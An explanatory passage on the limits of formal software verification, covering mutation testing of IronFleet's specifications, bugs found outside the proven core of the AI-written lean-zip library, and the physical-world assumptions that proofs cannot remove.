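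Software can also look for gaps by damaging a program on purpose and checking whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this for IronFleet. It made random changes to each of three functions until one disabled the handling of repeated requests but still passed verification. This took an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function. An AI that understands the code could probably choose more useful changes.

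These methods are better at finding errors in specifications than in assumptions. A user can recognise a badly sorted list, but can't tell from such examples whether a network repeats messages or a processor leaks secrets through timing. In 2026 the programming-languages researcher Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, which the proof depended on being correct, and a way to crash lean-zip through an unverified archive reader. Fonseca and colleagues had found their bugs in the same kinds of places nine years earlier.

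As AI makes proofs easier to produce, it can also verify the shim layer, the start-up code and the archive reader, which would shorten the list of assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues estimated that verifying the communication code would have prevented about half of the shim bugs. The seL4 developers think researchers could in principle eliminate all the assumptions on their published list, but some assumptions about the physical world would always remain. AI can't prove how high the next tsunami will be or whether a pilot will obey an advisory, so people will still have to justify such assumptions with measurements.
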